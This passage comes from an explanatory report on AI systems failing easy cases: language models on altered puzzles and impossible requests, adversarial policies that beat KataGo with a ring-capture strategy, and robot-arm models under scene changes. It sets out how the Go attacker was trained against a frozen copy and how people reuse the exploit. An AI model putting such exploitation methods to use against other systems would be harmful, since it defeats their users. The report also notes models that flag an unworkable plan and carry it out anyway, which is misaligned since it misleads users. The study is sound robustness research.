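| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Average of nine models | 68% | 52% | 62% |

Rewording the questions raised all nine models' scores, by 5 to 19 points. On average, it recovered about two-thirds of what they had lost between the puzzles and the unpuzzles, so the familiar text caused much of the drop. But some errors must have another cause, because the reworded versions had no famous text to recall and 62% is still a poor score on questions that are supposed to be obvious. A few of the reworded questions may also have been less clear than the researchers intended, since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them before the researchers checked them.

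The models' written solutions are more direct evidence of recall. Four people checked them for assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. They found these in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers, and 22 of those were almost exactly the original solution. Recalled material didn't always lead to a wrong answer, as with the chameleons.

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. They changed a number or a condition so that each puzzle kept its form but had a different answer. The leading models among the 11 they tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, where people outperformed them. The best of five small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 74 correct answers, at most half of the total.

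A variant could be unfair if its new wording had more than one reasonable answer, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote the question whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. For 43 open-ended variants, they also made a second version that limited the choice of answers, for example to three candidates. A model that gives the stock answer to the open question but picks the right answer from the list probably has the necessary knowledge, although guessing among three options would succeed a third of the time. Telling models to reason in a more structured way reliably improved their results on the variants but did not close the gap.

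### Alice's brothers and sisters

Models also fail on some easy problems that don't resemble a famous one. In a journal article published in January 2026, Nezhurina et al. told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Models often left her out of the count.

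One control changed only the numbers. The reasoning stayed the same, and the numbers were so small that the arithmetic was never hard, yet a model's accuracy could rise or fall sharply. The researchers also asked easier questions of a similar form. Models did well on these, so they had no general difficulty reading the sentences or handling the numbers.

Accuracy varied sharply with the numbers in the problem, and some of this variation persisted even in the much-improved reasoning models. This suggests that the models relied on details that should not matter, since a model that reliably applied the rule "add one for Alice" would do equally well with any small numbers.

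Length causes a different kind of failure. Malek and colleagues also gave models logical formulas and asked which of four assignments of true and false to the variables would make each formula true. On short formulas with 16 variables, o1 was always right. On formulas three times as deep, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The deeper formulas require many more steps, though each step is as simple as before. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. People also make slips in long, tedious work, so this is weaker evidence of brittleness than a wrong answer about Alice's family.

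### Requests that cannot work

The car-wash question depends on an unstated condition. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that also depend on one, and in each the requested plan cannot work. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, paying with a photograph of banknotes, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request contains numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passes if it points out that the plan cannot work and does not carry out the task. Wu and colleagues call the benchmark SaliTrap because the salient details distract from the condition that matters.

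The table gives results for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but complied | Carried out the task without objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps. Claude did better than GPT-5.5, the other leading model, on three of the four types of trap. The exception was the type in which a tool lacks a property it needs, as the slotted spoon does. GPT-5.5 avoided 53% of those traps and Claude only 30%. The models also failed more often on requests with more numbers.

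GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, often pointed out the problem and then did the task anyway, so a user who asks it for a plan will often get both a warning and an unworkable plan. Wu and colleagues report that it complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognised the trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including them lowers the figure to about 60%, compared with under 20% for Claude Opus 4.7 by the same calculation.

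To test whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues returned to these cases, in which four of the models had noticed the problem and complied. When asked about the underlying fact without the task or its numbers, all four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They did equally well when the researchers kept the task but pointed out the trap.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense they need and that the wording of the task suppresses it. The experiment supports this only for the cases it covered, in all of which the model had already mentioned the problem and so could be expected to know the relevant fact. For most of the 12 models, most failures were answers that raised no objection at all. The experiment did not retest those, and some of them may come from missing knowledge.

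General instructions that didn't identify the trap also helped. Wu and colleagues tested them on two models by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. Telling the model to check first whether the task was physically possible worked best. Requiring a verdict on feasibility before the answer helped less, perhaps because the model sometimes wrote the verdict and then ignored it. Every request in SaliTrap is a trap, so these results can't show whether the same instruction would make a model object to sensible requests.

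### How the leading models do on easy questions

By November 2026, the best models had few problems left with easy questions in text. The top five models answered about 97% of the questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues recorded the wrong answers of 18 models on the exam, and 73% of those answers were errors of visual perception. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and another asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Most of the remaining errors are therefore more like miscounting the legs of an animal in a picture than like recommending a walk to the car wash.

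On the stricter consistency score, the same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of about 86%. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 right answers out of 16. A rule that required only one right answer per variant would not produce scores this low. The chance of at least one error in four answers is at most four times the error rate, so under that rule a model that is right 96% of the time would pass at least 84% of the families.

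Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, so that an error on one try makes an error on another no more likely. The chance of 16 right answers in a row is then

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The actual average was far higher, so the errors are not independent. They all fall in about one family in seven, where the models must get roughly a fifth of their answers wrong.

This makes the drop from 97% to 86% less alarming than it may seem, because scattered errors at the same rate would have caused a much larger drop. The five models all succeeded at least once in every family, so users should be able to correct many of the remaining errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer. That won't help with a prompt that a model gets wrong more often than right. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one passed only 18.6% of the families.

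### What a collection of failures measures

Kelly and colleagues took their categories from mistakes that people had shared on social media. They kept only questions that some model had got wrong and on which a failure would look absurd. SaliTrap's selection was stricter. A strong reasoning model tried each request, and if it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues kept requests that sounded natural and caused a failure, and preferred those that caused the worst failures. They say the benchmark does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

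A low score on questions chosen because a model got them wrong shows that the failures are repeatable, but not that they are common. Suppose a model answers 10,000 easy questions, gets 100 of them wrong, and a researcher makes a benchmark out of those 100. If the errors were random, the model will get about 99 right when it tries again. If it fails the same questions every time, it will get none right. Its error rate on easy questions is 1% in both cases, but its benchmark score is 99% in the first and 0% in the second.

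Random errors may account for part of the high scores on Humanity's First Exam. Each of the five models used for the selection tried each candidate question four times, and a question was kept if any of the 20 answers was wrong. If every model had made random errors on 3% of its tries, 46% of the candidates would have been kept without being especially hard for any model.

Selection also affects comparisons between models, because a model whose failures were used to choose the questions is at a disadvantage against one that fails on different questions. Difficult benchmarks have the same problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded any question that the leading models of the time could answer, which guaranteed low initial scores.

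The car-wash question went through an informal version of this process. People try many questions on chatbots and share the ones that produce silly answers, but nobody counts the questions the chatbots got right.

UNPUZZLES started from famous puzzles instead of known failures, so its scores estimate how often models fail when a famous puzzle is made trivial. Few users change puzzles that way, however, and rewording has a smaller effect on more ordinary material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by about 20 points in law and ethics. Accuracy fell most in the subjects whose questions were most likely to have been in the training data.

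Selected failures are still useful for finding causes. Once researchers have a question that a model reliably gets wrong, they can change one thing at a time, as Jo did with the instructions and Malek and colleagues did with the wording.

### Missing reasoning, misread intent or the wrong prompt

Malek and colleagues take their results as a sign that language models imitate their training data instead of reasoning. The old solutions that turned up in answers to new questions support this view. The reworded unpuzzles count against its strongest form, because a model that solves the problem about football fans can do the reasoning needed for the one about chameleons. The results still support the narrower claim that whether a model uses that reasoning depends on wording that should be irrelevant. This is a serious weakness in a system that has to deal with unfamiliar situations, since a superficial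 resemblance to something familiar may be enough to trigger the wrong method.

Another possibility is that the model interprets the words correctly but answers the question it infers the user meant. People make similar guesses when they suspect a typo in a famous puzzle with one number changed, or when a friend asks whether to walk to the car wash and they assume the car is already there, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask. Such guesses are often helpful, and a chatbot that took every typo literally would be worse for most users.

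The experiments suggest that misread intent is unlikely to explain most of the failures. When Jo told the model that the car was in the driveway, it still recommended walking 70% of the time. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 used the new number, so it had not assumed a typing error. The wrong answers in Wunderlich's test mostly discussed distance and fuel and didn't mention any assumption about where the car was. Misread intent may explain more of the cases in SaliTrap where a model pointed out the problem and continued. The model may have taken the request as a hypothetical exercise or given the user's instructions too much weight.

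Wu and colleagues favour a third explanation, poor elicitation, in which the model has the knowledge it needs but the prompt fails to bring it out. Jo's results are good evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that never chose driving in Wunderlich's test, and Wunderlich concluded that the right answer was not accessible to these models. But it scored 85% when Jo told it to describe the task before answering.

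When Claude Sonnet 4.5, given no instructions, recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This correction is only partly reassuring, because only someone who already knows the right answer would ask that question. A prompt that reveals the trap in a SaliTrap request has the same drawback. Instructions to state the goal, or to check that a plan can work, are more useful because a developer can add them without knowing which unusual request will come.

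Missing reasoning is also hard to tell apart from a failure of elicitation. A person who could work out that the car must be at the car wash, but only when told to think about the goal, would have the ability but not the habit of using it. Training can build such a habit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on 4.5 under the same short instructions, which shows that newer models can make better use of a prompt. To test a model for this habit, researchers would have to mix trick questions with ordinary ones without hinting which is which. They could then count needless objections as well as missed traps.

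## A simple Go strategy that beats superhuman programs

AI systems can fail on easy cases even when they are much better than people at the task as a whole. The board game Go is a good test of this, because programs have beaten its best players for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a strategy that usually beats KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, even though it loses to amateurs.

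In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide a game. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

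### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo also searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, and each position it adds to the tree counts as one visit. On its own turns in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest score

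V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for that move. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number after move c, and α sets how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has hardly examined.

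KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted the policy to match the moves that the search selected, and the value to predict which side won. The training distribution therefore consists mostly of positions that KataGo's own style of play produces, and the network gets little practice with shapes that seldom arise from it. Self-play can also hide a mistake. If both sides misjudge a group as safe, neither attacks it, and the result of the game doesn't reveal the error.

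KataGo's developer, David Wu, knew that self-play leaves gaps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which was a reason to hope that any remaining gaps were small, although actual training is not guaranteed to converge in this way.

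### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had a much smaller network, which started from random values and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network, but not to read its parameters. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

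A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but the true figure was about 1%. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and the first attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

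The researchers trained a second attacker against the version with this rule, and it found the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group and wrongly treats it as safe. Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### One game

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker's opening moves were poor, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. A strong human player in its position would also have had a large advantage.

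At move 20, the attacker began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 it slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones formed a closed ring, with some of the attacker's stones inside it and others closing in from outside.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin. The analyst thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found those moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring. In such games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

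### Win rates, human players and other programs

The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but it stayed above one half at every level tested.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

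The attacker is otherwise a weak player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and settled at about a novice's rank. With 512 visits, KataGo has an estimated rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human player at the time. On the usual scale, KataGo would be expected to win 98% of games against that player. Ratings assume that a player who beats a champion is stronger than a beginner, so no rating for the attacker could predict both its wins against KataGo and its losses to beginners.

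People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

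Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Other people have since beaten several more programs with ring attacks, so the weakness isn't specific to one network's parameters.

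### What goes wrong inside the network

To isolate the effect of the ring, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position had a complete ring. The other had a broken ring, but the best move, the likely winner and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's internal values for the two positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one value for every point on the board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring broke. Moving a stone had no such effect in a control pair where the ring was already broken. The same channels also changed after KataGo trained on ring positions. This is good evidence that the network processes rings differently from other groups, but it doesn't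 show where the error starts, because smaller differences appeared in earlier layers.

Wu has suggested a cause. The network may work out a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, layer by layer. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it began, so the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight. The study of internal values did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the network relies on a shortcut that works for nearly every group in normal play. Rings are very uncommon there, so self-play would seldom penalise the shortcut.

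### Why more search did not cure the error

Unlimited search would find the right move because it would follow every line of play to the end of the game. KataGo can search only a small fraction of those lines, and it uses the network to choose which. The network supplies both P(c) and V(c), so if it treats the ring as safe, a move that defends the ring looks like a wasted turn and gets few visits. The search corrects the mistake only if it happens to reach positions close to the capture.

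KataGo is more likely to find a winning move when it searches with more visits. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

However, an attacker that trains against deeper search can set deeper traps. The decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games against KataGo with relatively little search, and 8.4 moves before in games against KataGo with 10 million visits. If the search had to consider five options at every turn, looking two moves further ahead would take 25 times as many visits. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

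### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu added hand-picked positions with rings to KataGo's training, so that about 0.08% of its self-play games began from one. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched networks, and its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%. It still won by capturing rings, though it now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

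Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from these games to the training, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Another attacker, which formed larger, oblong rings, then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its final round of training took less than 1% of the computation used to train that network, although much more had gone into the earlier attackers it was built from.

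Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. Go prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. This attacker set up places where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The rule then stopped KataGo from capturing one back, so a dead group of the attacker's came back to life. The attack worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, even though the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. It worked much less well against deeper search, and not at all after KataGo had trained on examples.

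### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patch used very few attack positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried using more. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. When they were training KataGo, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.

Each new version of KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers when it used a modest amount of search. But the ninth attacker, which no version had trained against, beat the final version in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the final version lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from.

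The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and someone who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo evidently learned a narrower defense. Similarly, training AlexNet on objects in unusual poses did little to help it recognize objects it had not trained on.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence, because defending against any one attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks is the bottleneck, and it took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

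### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, and Wu suspected that its small filters make it more likely to learn local rules that fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 search visits, and with twice as many it won two of three games against professionals.

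The new transformer program, using 65,536 visits, still lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at its strongest setting and found this easier than beating a patched KataGo.

A test on a small 11 by 11 board makes it less likely that the transformer failed because it had too few layers to take in a large ring. In one position with a ring, black was winning, but the program estimated white's chance of winning at 80% with 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%.

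These results are strong evidence against convolution as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining candidate, because all these programs learned, or probably learned, from games against themselves. But they didn't train a strong program any other way for comparison, so the fault could also lie in deep learning more generally. A lack of ring positions in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo kept failing on new rings after training on many others.

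In the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter wrote that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. Nearly all the attacks that work against deep search use rings, which suggests one persistent fault. However, most of these attackers started from an earlier ring attacker, so they were likely to find more rings. Two attackers started from a version that did not yet use rings. One found the trick with the two stones, and the other found another ring attack, which worked well only against limited search.

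### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks were still improving as of May 2026, according to the project's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. Tseng and colleagues tested no network newer than May 2024, and they left out a larger type that KataGo began to release that month. Their win rates therefore may not hold for the networks of 2026, which have had two more years of training.

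Researchers still use KataGo to analyse games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a game from KataGo's predictions of which player will own each point. The researchers varied the search between 20 and 200 visits on KataGo's self-play games, and the results stayed stable. This check is sensible for ordinary positions, but it could not reveal a misjudgement that persists at every level of search, or one about shapes that self-play rarely produces.

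### Average play and the worst case

Let w(o) be the chance that a program beats opponent o, and p(o) the share of its games that are against that opponent. Then

average performance = sum of p(o) × w(o) over all opponents

worst-case performance = the smallest w(o)

Ratings and tournaments estimate average performance. KataGo's average is excellent because it almost never meets an opponent who uses the ring attack. Its worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits was 2.7% or lower, and years of progress in ordinary play had not removed the weakness. Better play may even have made the weakness worse. Tseng and colleagues found that both their transformer and a convolutional program trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger. An early, weak version of KataGo was harder to beat with some of the attacks, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive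 moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack.

KataGo's losses stand out because they were so easy to avoid. Poor worst-case play alone would not be surprising, since no Go program plays perfectly. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. A system fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions at certain moments and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. Every version of KataGo they attacked fails. An amateur could nearly always escape their main ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

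### The objection that someone had to search for it

KataGo's defenders can argue that these losses are weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. Finding the attack took about a million games against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt, and the attacker chose each move to make KataGo fail. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, which suggests that the weakness rarely decides an ordinary game. The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo doesn't measure how often rings arise by chance. Human robustness also depends on which opponents one counts, so KataGo might pass the test against people who are simply trying to play well.

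The objection is much weaker where someone has a reason to make the system fail. The search has to succeed only once. Afterwards, a person can learn the method from game records and use it against programs whose networks the attacker never had access to. The attack also doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a developer can't block it by having the program memorise a few games.

Self-play also leaves gaps that show up in ordinary games, not just under the ring attack. The transformer lost one of its three games against professionals, after misplaying a notoriously complicated opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from that opening to the training. The transformer had trained without those positions.

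That opening is hard for people too, but ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, one side keeps threatening capture and the other has only one way to escape each time, until the chase reaches the edge of the board or other stones. Go programs have often misjudged ladders, even with thousands of visits per move, because the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing separate code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. He could do this because ladders were a familiar problem, whereas nobody knew that rings could reliably beat KataGo until the attacker did it.

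## Robot arms when the objects on the table are moved

Like a Go program, a robot arm makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In many research labs, a vision-language-action model now makes these decisions. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of the arm's joints and gripper, usually several before it takes in new images. Developers typically train a vision-language model further on demonstrations, most of which people recorded by steering a robot by remote control. The model learns to reproduce the movements a person made in each situation.

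### A test that repeats the training tasks

Developers often compare these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 with 40 tabletop tasks and 50 demonstrations of each. Leading models succeed in well over 90% of attempts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores reveal little, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects' starting positions changed by amounts too small to notice. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, so a model that had memorised one movement per task could score highly.

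In one task, the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". In another scene, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

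Of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. On one group of ten tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

### Camera, starting pose and wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table gives success rates for two of the models on six of these kinds of change.

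| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that views the scene from outside, and some of the changes they call modest doubled its distance from the table. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the arm's wrist, and a version without that camera scored 16.8% after the same viewpoint changes.

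The models' tolerance of reworded instructions was a weakness. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks of picking up different objects, and clearly worse only on long tasks. They then asked it for the tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup. If a scene in the training data always comes with the same instruction, a model can identify the task from the scene alone, without learning what the words mean.

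Newer models have closed part of the gap. The best of the 2025 models succeeded in 69.6% of the benchmark's altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a model with no extra training on such changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for another model, which succeeded in 96.2% of tasks when the starting pose changed but only 60.9% after camera changes. A third model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

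### Whether the models replay what they learned

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised sequences of movements. This can't be the whole explanation, because success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras. The results of the camera changes are also evidence against it, because a memorised movement would still work when only the camera has moved.

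In one experiment from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an October 2026 benchmark, something changed while the arm was working, and a program then replayed actions recorded in an undisturbed run. In the tests with π0.5, the replay succeeded 98.8% of the time after the camera had moved, compared with 16.3% for π0.5. When the target had moved, the replay never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 50.4% of attempts.

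So π0.5 was doing more than replaying movements. It seems to have linked its movements to where things appear in the camera image, a shortcut that works only while the camera stays in place. Replaying the recording also worked 98.8% of the time after the lighting changed, so a model's success under new lighting is weak evidence that it perceives the scene well.

### Changes in the middle of a task

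The main part of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 models on eight of LIBERO's tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the arm starts and 20 made while it is working. The changes made before the start lowered the models' success rates by 25 to 42 percentage points. Those made during the task lowered them by 26.5 points on average, and by at least 16.7 points for every model.

| Change during the task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
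|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Lighting changes | 94.2% | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Target moves as the arm approaches | 5.4% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Arm loses the object while carrying it | 17.1% | 66.2% | 1.3% |
| Average of all 20 changes | 64.6% | 73.8% | 81.8% |

LingBot-VA had the best average of the 17 models, but it almost never recovered after losing an object. The simulator puts the lost object in a clear spot within the arm's reach, so a person would simply pick it up again.

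Pausing the arm after a change raised the success rates of four of the five models tested by 19 to 28 points, but the pause may have kept the disturbance from taking effect instead of helping the arm cope with it. After a pause, π0.5 succeeded in 94% of attempts in which the target had moved, compared with 73% when the target was in a new place from the start. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot's stopping and recovery strategies can themselves become unsafe in unfamiliar conditions.

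Several changes at once can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. When Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, it did consistently worse than multiplying the two effects would predict. Multiplying the effects had worked for most image classifiers tested on objects that were both rotated and resized.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much sharper drop. π0.5 scored 92.5% when an object had a new colour and 70.0% when it fitted its container differently, but 12.5% with both changes. However, five very different models all scored between 9% and 13% with both changes, close to what a model would score by completing only one of the eight tasks, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible.

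### How a small error grows

When a robot arm reaches slightly too far to the left, the next image it gets differs a little from every demonstration, because the people who recorded the demonstrations seldom made that mistake. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong movement takes it further from the situations it learned from. A classifier's errors do not build up this way, because mislabeling one photograph does not make it more likely to mislabel the next.

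Suppose that eₜ is the arm's distance from the demonstrated path after t steps, and that every step adds a fresh error of 1 mm in the same direction:

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + 1 mm

The number a is the factor by which the model's existing error grows or shrinks at each step. If a is 0.8, the model corrects a fifth of the error. If a is 1, the error stays the same. If a is 1.2, the unfamiliar view makes the error 20% worse.

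| Value of a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 187 mm |

If each step multiplies the arm's existing error by 1.2 and adds up to 1 mm of new error, the arm can end up almost 19 cm off course after 20 steps. Halving the new errors would still leave it more than 9 cm off. Teaching the model to correct its errors helps far more. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.8 instead, the total never exceeds 5 mm. However, smooth, successful demonstrations contain few examples of such corrections.

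### Learning from corrected failures

Developers can supply the missing examples by collecting a model's failures and correcting them. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 attempt simulated tasks and collected the failed attempts. A motion planner, a program that calculates a workable path for the arm, then produced corrected versions, which the researchers added to the training data. They tested the resulting model on objects and cluttered scenes absent from training, with 75 attempts at each task.

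| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With failure guidance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Put fruit in a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

The corrected failures added 1,000 examples to 1,500 successful ones, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

The last column adds a second action generator, which learned only from failures. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. At each step, the new method takes the refinement that the success generator proposes and subtracts a multiple λ of the one that the failure generator proposes:

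λ = α × (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two proposals, and α sets the overall strength. When the arm first reaches for an object, successful and failed attempts look similar, so θ is near zero and the failure generator has almost no effect. Its effect grows when the proposals diverge, for example as a grasp starts to slip.

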